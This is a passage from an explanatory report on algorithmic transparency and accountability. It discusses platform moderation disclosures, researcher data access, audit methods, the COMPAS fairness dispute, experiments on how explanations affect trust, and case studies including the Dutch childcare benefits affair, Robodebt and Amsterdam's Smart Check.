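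Researchers can compare the database entries with the moderation totals that platforms publish in periodic reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research finding that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded none in the database. Kaushal and colleagues found some automated decisions from both platforms, though these may have been only partly automated. A later research review in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes similar significant inconsistencies between social media platforms' entries and their reports. It adds that platforms formally comply with the rules but leave out many of the optional details.

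An inconsistency means that at least one of the two accounts is wrong or that they define something differently. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the platform wrote both. If it misclassifies decisions the same way in its entries and its report, the totals will still match.

### Access to platforms' internal data

To check a platform's account of itself, researchers need data that the platform did not prepare for publication. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them request it from very large platforms and search engines, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and is studying a systemic risk in the EU. If the platform does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets,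 the platform can ask the regulator to amend the request.

In 2026, researchers have a legal route to platforms' internal data that their predecessors lacked. Their access is limited, and they have to know what to ask for. A researcher who has never seen how a platform stores its decisions may have trouble specifying the right table.

Before the rules took effect, researchers depended on companies' goodwill. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) describes a study of chatbots during German state elections in 2024, conducted with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The team asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people included certain election terms in their prompts. Microsoft provided some figures for specific keywords, mostly by month. The team could not refine its questions after seeing the first results, which researchers normally do when they have the data themselves.

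### Testing outputs without seeing the formula

Outsiders who can submit cases to a system can learn a good deal about it without internal data, by changing one fact at a time and comparing the outputs. An auditor might submit two invented benefit claims that are identical except that one claimant has moved house. If that claim scores one point higher in repeated tests, the move raised the score. Social scientists have long tested employers in a similar way, with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

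Journalists at ProPublica used a records request to obtain scores from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years. They compared the tool's outputs for real people because they could not submit invented defendants to it.

COMPAS had given medium or high scores to about 45 percent of black defendants who did not face new charges, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants who did not. These are false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had marked as risks. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

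Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, about 63 percent of black defendants with medium or high scores later faced new charges, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with such scores. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Northpointe considered a calibrated score fair because it gives a judge the same information about every defendant.

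Both sides could be right about the numbers. In the invented example below, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but people in group A reoffend more often overall:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Reoffend in total (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
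| Do not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, marked high risk (false positive rate) | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

A high score means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both groups. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high score. The tool also marks half of group B's reoffenders as low risk, compared with a quarter of group A's.

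The relation holds in general. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of people marked high risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool correctly marks a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and for each of these it wrongly marks (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

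If *v* is the same for two groups but *p* differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same *m*, unless the tool never wrongly marks anyone or catches no reoffenders. Better code cannot remove this conflict unless it makes the tool's predictions perfect.

A court could equalise the false positive rates in the example by treating about 286 of the 500 high-risk people in group A as low risk. If it picked them at random, about 171 of them would reoffend. People with the same score would also be treated differently because of their group. The audit can show this choice but can't settle whether the result is worse than the original inequality, which is a moral and political question.

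Both sides also measured reoffending by new charges. If the police treat the two groups differently, as in Creel's example, the base rates partly reflect policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to biased data.

ProPublica did not need the formula to establish that the error rates differed, and Northpointe could reply without revealing it. But the data could not show which of a defendant's answers had raised his score, or whether the company had considered a version with more equal error rates. Answering those questions would require information from inside the company.

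### What auditors can learn from outside and inside

Laws that demand audits often leave it vague what an audit is, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes. New York's rules specify what auditors must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they leave open how the auditor gets access to the software and what evidence to collect. An auditor with query access can submit inputs and see outputs. One with inside access can also examine such things as the code, the data and the records of past runs. The benefits office shows why the difference matters:

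| Question | Query access | Inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Does moving house raise a claimant's score? | Yes, the auditor can change that fact and compare scores | Yes, she can read the rule |
| Did the program use an old address file in March? | No, because she supplies the addresses herself | Yes, if the office kept a log |
| How often does the program flag honest people? | No, because invented claimants commit no fraud | Only if someone investigated a suitable sample of cases |
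| What do caseworkers do after a flag? | No | Only if she can also see case files or talk to staff |

Query access is useful for the first kind of question, especially if nobody can follow the model's inner workings. But an auditor can submit only a limited number of cases. She could try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant, but 30 such facts have more than a billion combinations. If the program has an unusual rule for one rare combination, she will probably miss it, while a programmer reading the code might see it at once.

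An operator might also treat test cases differently from real ones. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, and software could also be written to recognise an auditor's account. Inside access makes this harder to hide, provided the auditor can confirm that the code she reads is the code the operator runs.

An auditor with inside access usually depends to some degree on the company that grants it, which may choose her, pay her and limit what she can publish. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring software declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

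Auditors in New York often have limited access to the hiring software they audit. Most employers lease this software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the developer's system or training data. An auditor can calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet of results without learning why the ratios differ.

### Why chatbot audits need data on real use

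Chatbots are easy to query, so outsiders have audited their answers many times. An auditor can ask hundreds of questions about an election and count the mistakes. Audits that use a company's interface for programmers may be misleading, however, because the chatbot's answers there may differ from those that ordinary users see.

Marsh's main objection is that such audits reveal little about harm to society unless researchers know what people ask. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful answer every time, but only 50 people a year use it. Another gets a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, and 2 million people a year use it. The first produces 50 harmful answers and the second 20,000, yet an audit that tested each prompt 100 times would make the first look a hundred times worse. Even 20,000 harmful answers might do little damage if nobody believed them, and neither an audit nor usage data can show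 whether people did.

Several AI companies publish figures on how people use their products, but Marsh argues that this lets the companies control how that use is presented, and that they focus on its use for work. There are also outside collections, including one of more than three million donated ChatGPT conversations, but the donors may not resemble other users. Marsh proposes a public tool modelled on Google Trends that would show how often people ask about a topic while protecting their privacy.

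In the German election study, the researchers used Microsoft's figures to confirm that voters were turning to the chatbot more often as the elections approached. Election-related prompts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 per state in August 2024 to more than 6,000 per state in September, when the elections took place. The researchers still did not know what voters had asked, so they could not check whether their test questions resembled the real ones.

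## Experiments on how transparency affects people

Researchers study how disclosures affect readers by running experiments in which they give people different information about the same decision and compare their reactions. An audit can establish whether a disclosure is true, but it can't measure these effects.

Suppose researchers write two versions of the benefits office's refusal letter. One only announces the refusal, and the other adds that two late reports and a change of address led to it. If they randomly give each of 1,000 volunteers one of the letters, a clear difference between the two groups' answers is very probably due to the extra sentence.

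Researchers can measure how much people trust the office or its software, whether they understand the decision and consider it fair, whether they notice a mistake, and whether they would appeal. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose an office refuses a woman's application because her score wrongly counts a move last year. A longer letter that gives this reason should help her understand the refusal, trust it less and appeal. Someone with a correct score might read the same kind of letter and decide not to appeal. A claim that transparency "works" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the outcome.

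### Access to an algorithm and reasons for a decision

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, whose definition of transparency requires both access and explanation, tested the two separately in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). The study used two scenarios: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision had a larger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible. Some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not robust across the two scenarios, so a result about visas may not hold for welfare.

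Access may still help claimants if experts use it to find errors, but an experiment that measures only claimants' trust will miss that benefit.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. Explanations again increased trust, but access also affected it, which it had not done in the original study. Both effects were greater where officials had more discretion.

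Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, measured perceived fairness instead of trust. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans publicly in advance so that they could not quietly change their predictions to fit the results. About 4,250 people in Germany each read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student who wanted to join a master's programme. The researchers varied whether an official or a computer had decided, and what reason the notice gave.

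This table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with a notice that gave no reason:

| Reason in the notice | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule and what decided this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

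Giving reasons specific to the individual case had by far the largest effect, especially when a computer had made the decision. Participants rated the computer's decisions about 0.6 points lower than an official's when they received no reasons, but about 0.2 points lower when they received reasons about the case.

But participants could not check any of these reasons. The mother's notice might cite a lack of places at the daycare centres she had chosen, for example, and participants could not call the centres to confirm this. The results show that specific reasons make a decision seem fairer, but reasons invented by an office could have the same effect.

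### Explanations with no content

The notice that cited only the "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings although it contained almost no information. Henning and Langenbach included it partly because of a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request with no reason, and 94 percent agreed if the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93 percent agreed.

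Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third was told how certain each recommendation was and that the app used the mother's details to calculate, for example, her minimum calorie intake.

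| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People given empty explanations trusted the app nearly as much as those given detailed ones, and felt they understood it at least as well. Both groups were wrong to think they understood it, because the app was a mock-up that showed everyone the same meals. It had no algorithm, so even the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place.

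Groups of ten are too small to establish how large the effect is, and all the participants had a background in IT. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Some people may have chosen the salad because of that promise, not simply because they had received an explanation.

The much larger German experiment partly confirms the result. When a computer decided, the empty reason raised perceived fairness only about a quarter as much as a reason about the individual case did. But when an official decided on a university application, participants rated the empty reason about as fair as reasons about the applicant's case, and fairer than a statement of the general rule.

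*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on software that gives recommendations to users of online police services. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form increased trust, including trust-related behaviour. They suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains.

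Empty or misleading explanations, however, do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. People given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those given none. Participants tended to rely on their own intuitions. Perhaps people are harder to fool about a song they can judge for themselves than about a calorie calculation. If so, a bogus explanation would fairly easily reassure a benefits claimant who knows nothing about fraud scores.

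### How much to tell people

Most of these studies used imaginary decisions, but Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 students on an online course who were waiting for real grades. The students marked each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks because some students mark more harshly or less accurately than others. Each student also marked their own essay, so Kizilcec could tell who had expected a better result.

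He randomly assigned the students to three levels of information. Some saw only their grade. Others also read a short description of how the algorithm corrected for bias and inaccuracy. The rest got the description along with the original marks from their peers and the adjustments to them. Their average trust, on a scale of 0 to 6, was:

| What students saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
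|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concluded that describing the procedure restored disappointed students' trust, and that giving them more information eroded it again. He suggested that the original marks either confused the students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

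The study is weak evidence for the general claim that an interface can be too transparent, though it is widely cited for it. The description closed a 1.16-point gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students, but about 40 percent of that change came from lower trust among the satisfied students, whom Kizilcec considers unaffected. The six groups averaged only 17 students each, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

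"Trust" is also a loose name for what he measured, which was the average of students' answers to four questions: how well they understood the grading, whether it was fair, whether it was accurate, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. A student who saw her original marks, fully understood the adjustment and thought it unfair could get the same score as one who was merely confused, though these are very different problems for a university deciding what to publish.

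The drop in trust at the highest level of transparency could have been justified. If the original marks showed a student that her peers disagreed widely about her essay, she had a reason to trust the grade less. Kizilcec did not test whether the students who lost trust had received less accurate grades.

### Votes and reasons in a collective decision

People may also need to accept decisions made by a vote they lost. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether it depends on what losers can see of other people's votes and reasons.

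In one experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Before voting, about half of them spent 45 minutes talking about their lives and opinions with an interviewer powered by a language model. Separately, about half of the participants saw a chart of the interviewees after voting. The chart arranged interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal, based on their interviews. Viewers could click on an interviewee to read about her background and hear recordings of her explaining her experiences. All participants then learned whether the proposal had passed, and the result always went against their own vote.

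Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. That is enough to move an average participant above about 76 percent of those who had not seen the chart. Reported understanding of how the decision was reached rose by 0.77 standard deviations. Willingness to abide by the result rose by 0.34, though this effect was less certain. The chart seems to have made people accept the process more, but it hardly changed their support for the proposals themselves.

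Among people who had done the interview, the chart's effect on trust was only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues speculate that these people had put more into the process and were more resentful about losing.

The result was not real, though. To make every participant lose, the researchers picked a different crowd for each side, so supporters of the $30 wage saw a chart on which most people opposed it, and opponents saw one on which most people supported it. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, but it means participants felt they understood how the group had reached a decision it had never made. One participant had doubted the percentages but was reassured by hearing a genuine recording from their own interview.

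The chart also combined several kinds of transparency, including the spread of opinion, people's life stories and their voices, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered or whether a plain table of votes would have worked as well.

### Why higher trust is a poor measure of success

Trust in software is well placed if it rises when the software is sound and falls when it is faulty. A government that wants people to accept its software may treat any increase in trust as good news, even if the software is faulty.

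Suppose the benefits office has two fraud programs. One is almost always right, and the other wrongly refuses 400 of every 1,000 claimants. Researchers test two letters. A friendly letter assures claimants that the office has considered their case carefully. A detailed letter lists the facts behind the score, so that claimants can check them. The invented results are:

| | Trust the sound program | Trust the faulty program | Average |
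|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly letter | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Detailed letter | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The friendly letter raises trust by 20 points for both programs, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. The detailed letter raises average trust by only 5 points, so a researcher who compared only the averages would recommend the friendly letter.

The friendly letter could harm people the program wrongly refused by making them less likely to appeal. If claimants appeal when they distrust the program, and the 400 people it wrongly refused trust it as often as everyone else, then without an explanation 200 of them would appeal. The friendly letter would reduce this to 120, and the detailed letter would increase it to 280.

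To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers need to compare systems of different quality or include mistakes that participants could notice. The students in Kizilcec's experiment had some reason to trust the grading algorithm, because earlier research had found that similar adjustments made peer grades 30 percent more accurate. But nobody tested whether students would have trusted an algorithm that made grades worse just as much if it had been described the same way.

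Ratings of fairness have the same weakness. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer did very little. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court that relied on fairness ratings would have no reason to pay for a more thorough review.

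### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The experiments measured how participants used the model's advice, including when it was badly wrong.

In the main design, some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the result. The model used either two facts about each apartment (size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

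The simple version of the apartment-price model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this formula were better at predicting the model's output, which is good evidence that they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor version. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predictions.

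The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, although hardly anyone wants three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who saw the model's formula corrected its prediction less than those who did not, even though they could have spotted the problem from the formula. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, found the same result.

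In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment's combination of rooms was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less if they had not been warned, but there was no clear difference among those who had.

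This fits the idea that the formula gave people too much to look at, but does not prove it, because the warning told people directly to consider the odd layout, which might have helped whatever the original cause was.

The results suggest that a benefits office should ask caseworkers to assess a claim before they see its fraud score. They are weaker evidence against showing caseworkers how the score works. The participants were members of the public who priced a series of apartments for a flat fee, and they had no particular reason to look for flaws in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who did have a reason, used the visible formula to work out which apartments would make the model fail. The formula distracted the participants but helped the researchers, which is consistent with Kemper and Kolkman's idea of a critical audience.

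In the first experiment, participants who saw the simple formula said they were slightly more confident in the model's predictions than those who saw only the complex model's output, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have wrongly concluded that they relied on the model more.

### Limits of experiments, and why they are still useful

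Most participants in these studies had nothing at stake. Someone who imagines being refused a daycare place does not have to find another one. Kizilcec's study is an exception, because the students' disappointment was real, and it strongly affected their reactions.

The samples also tend to leave out the people most affected. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society's account of a study of AI in welfare decisions, reports that people who do not receive benefits consistently overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers pay them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. Average results can also obscure differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding a human reviewer fully closed the fairness gap among White participants and conservatives but only partly among Black liberals.

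Officials may also react differently from the public. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already believed. Such officers might correct some of the software's mistakes, but they would also ignore correct recommendations when their own judgment was wrong.

An experiment usually lasts less than an hour, while a claimant may deal with the same office for years. A reassuring letter might calm her at first, then make her more suspicious after she discovers that it was wrong. A detailed letter could instead confuse people at first and become useful with practice.

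Researchers also learn little about institutions from experiments on individuals. Suppose that one reader in 1,000 would notice that the office's address file was out of date and tell a newspaper, which would then force the office to fix it. An experiment with 500 readers would have about a 61 percent chance of including no such reader. Even if it included one, she would barely affect the average. Researchers might conclude that publishing the file's date had no effect, although it could lead the office to correct thousands of scores.

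Despite these problems, experiments are still the best way to find out whether information changes people's reactions. An office that explains its decisions well may also answer the phone promptly and make fewer mistakes, so if a survey found that its claimants were more trusting, researchers could not tell whether the explanations were the reason. The developers of the 2050 Calculator had the same difficulty judging the effect of openness.

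Experimenters can also plant an error and know exactly where it is, whereas in a real benefits office nobody may know which refusals are wrong. And experiments can overturn assumptions that seem too obvious to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely, but participants did not.

The most useful next step would be to test letters on real claimants and have independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions in each group. Researchers could then see whether a letter prompted more appeals against wrong refusals without also encouraging hopeless ones. Where the law entitles claimants to an explanation, an office could not withhold it from half of them for an experiment, but it could compare two letters that both meet the legal standard.

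## Case studies of whether disclosure led to correction

An experiment that compares two versions of a letter ends long before a tribunal could rule or a minister resign. To study these later events, researchers reconstruct what happened to real systems from court records, official reports, news stories and interviews with people who took part. They put the events in order and look for what made the people in charge change the system or stop using it.

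The order of events can rule out some causes. A report published after a cancellation did not prompt it, although fear of the report might have. Confirming a cause is harder. If a newspaper story appeared two weeks before a cancellation, the story may have prompted it, or an internal review may have been about to end the system anyway. Minutes, official statements and comparisons with similar systems that stayed in use help identify the cause.

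### Counting cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 systems that government agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched public documents, then studied 12 of the systems in depth and interviewed 23 people. They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed, so a system can appear in several rows:

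| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action | 19 |
| The agency worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |

This list contains only systems that agencies stopped, so it can't show how often critical journalism achieves nothing. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) partly fixes this by studying 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which succeeded. But it leaves out algorithms that drew no campaign, and its selection favored cases with enough public documents to build a timeline.

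A hypothetical example shows how much this selection could matter. If governments disclose the flaws of 1,000 systems and correct 20 of them as a result, the success rate is 2 percent. If researchers hear about 90 percent of the corrections but only 1 percent of the disclosures that nobody acted on, they will find 18 successes and about 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 64 percent. Case studies can therefore show how disclosure worked in a particular case, or at what step it failed, but they can't establish how often it works.

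Four well-known cases can be compared by what people knew, who knew it, how they found out, which forum could act and what that forum did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefits, according to *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the lasting effects of abandoned AI systems. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

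In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents knew that the tax authority wanted its money back, but not that a model had helped to select them. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of some families in 2017, but the affair continued. The risk profiles became public in 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state later paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused.

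The inquiry helps to explain the resignation, but it cannot explain why the authority stopped using the model, because that happened the year before the inquiry.

Knowing the model's formula would have done little to help most of these parents. The model selected applications for officials to check, but officials made the accusations, and strict rules could make a parent repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Access to internal records mattered more for proving discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority, which can demand such records, established that the model had factored in whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen.

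### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, and this method was never much of a secret. An economist writing for Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, recalls describing it in a 2017 article and thinking that the welfare agency couldn't possibly have used it. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, about 2,000 dollars each (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

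Critics could explain the arithmetic but had no authoritative public finding that the scheme was illegal. The government had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. The manager of the agency's appeals branch later admitted she had read neither this advice nor a key tribunal ruling. She said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

People who appealed to the tribunal sometimes won, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. They would have become public if the government had appealed to the second level, and it chose not to. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later inquiry's conclusion that this shielded the department from bad publicity. A claimant might get her own debt cancelled while the agency kept calculating everyone else's the same way.

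According to a speech in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, Senate inquiries could not obtain legal advice that the government received in March 2019, after a nurse challenged her debt with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The speech came from the party that had since replaced the government responsible, so it was hardly neutral, but the advice did emerge only later. Another claimant, Deanna Amato, then brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the government admitted that her debt was unlawful.

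The fullest disclosure about Robodebt came after the scheme had ended. A royal commission, which could compel evidence, obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other things, making algorithms available to independent experts and publishing tribunal decisions that raise important points of law. Publishing those decisions would probably have done more to stop Robodebt, because experts already understood the rule.

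The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, while the royal commission counted 57. The difference seems to be the royal commission's proposal to repeal the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, which bears most directly on what the public can find out. Consequences for individuals have also been slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the royal commission had referred, appeared more than two and a half years after the royal commission's report.

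### School grades in England

In 2020 England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on these rankings and on each school's past results. To simplify, if one pupil in 20 usually failed a subject at a school, the pupil ranked last in a class of 20 would fail, even if her teachers had expected her to pass.

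Ofqual published a long technical account of its grading algorithm. Few pupils can have read it, but they all received their grades, and many could see that these were lower than their teachers had expected. Students protested in the streets, and within days the government abandoned the algorithm's grades. Exam boards replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments, so Johnson and colleagues count this among the few cases in which the organisations responsible reversed past decisions on a large scale.

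The visible results mattered most here, but knowing about the method also mattered. Pupils could object that the algorithm had judged them by their school's history only because they knew that past results counted. One sentence about the method was enough to tell them this, and the rest of the technical account probably added little to the protests.

Although the forum acted quickly, it had no good alternative to the system it rejected. Teachers' assessments were generous, so grades rose well above those of earlier years and were harder to compare with them.

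### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to prevent a scandal by being open from the start. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and previous benefits but not nationality or gender.

The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, among others, and they approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members include people on benefits and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. The city went ahead even though the council called in March 2022 for an end to the project, arguing that the model was out of proportion when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

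In early 2023 the city also complied immediately with a records request from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. Data protection law prevented it from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

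| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on that measure but less accurate for Dutch applicants on the last one. Readers needed detailed figures, and the knowledge to use them, to see this, because a statement that the city had tested the model for bias would not have shown it.

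The city adjusted the training data until the gap on its chosen measure largely disappeared, then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them. A plausible cause of the increase was that over half of the cases in the training data had been labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off might have solved this problem, but it would not have explained the new bias.

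Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, cancelled the project in November 2023. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It promised a report on human bias in the process and has postponed it several times.

Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, which officials last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but gives no results from the pilot. It still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model is better than staff at choosing applications and treats most groups more equally than they do. A reader would conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective model for no reason.

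### Canadian visa applicants

Publication can also fail to connect with the people a system affects. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. It has published an impact assessment of the software and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' posts on Reddit.

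The government disclosed a fair amount. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse a visa, and they do not see the rules the software used. The model is a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a result. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department declined because those are harder to explain.

The assessment does not specify which facts about an applicant count, or what makes a case complex. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and the department has not released many of the supporting documents. It rated the system's impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

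The researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five forums. Roughly 5 percent, or about 160, were specifically about this type of visa. In one, the writer's friend had applied to pass through Canada on the way to Japan, with a layover of about four hours. He declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for his stay, and an officer refused him for insufficient funds. The writer asked how much would have been enough. Other writers advised applicants to prove they owned property, compared waiting times, or wondered whether an American visa would help.

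The two accounts barely overlap. Government documents describe how engineers built and checked the model, while applicants wanted to know how officers judge a bank balance. The assessment covers bias testing by gender but has little on nationality, which applicants thought important. It also treats the effects of a decision as reversible, but one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, and a visa that arrived a year later would have been too late.

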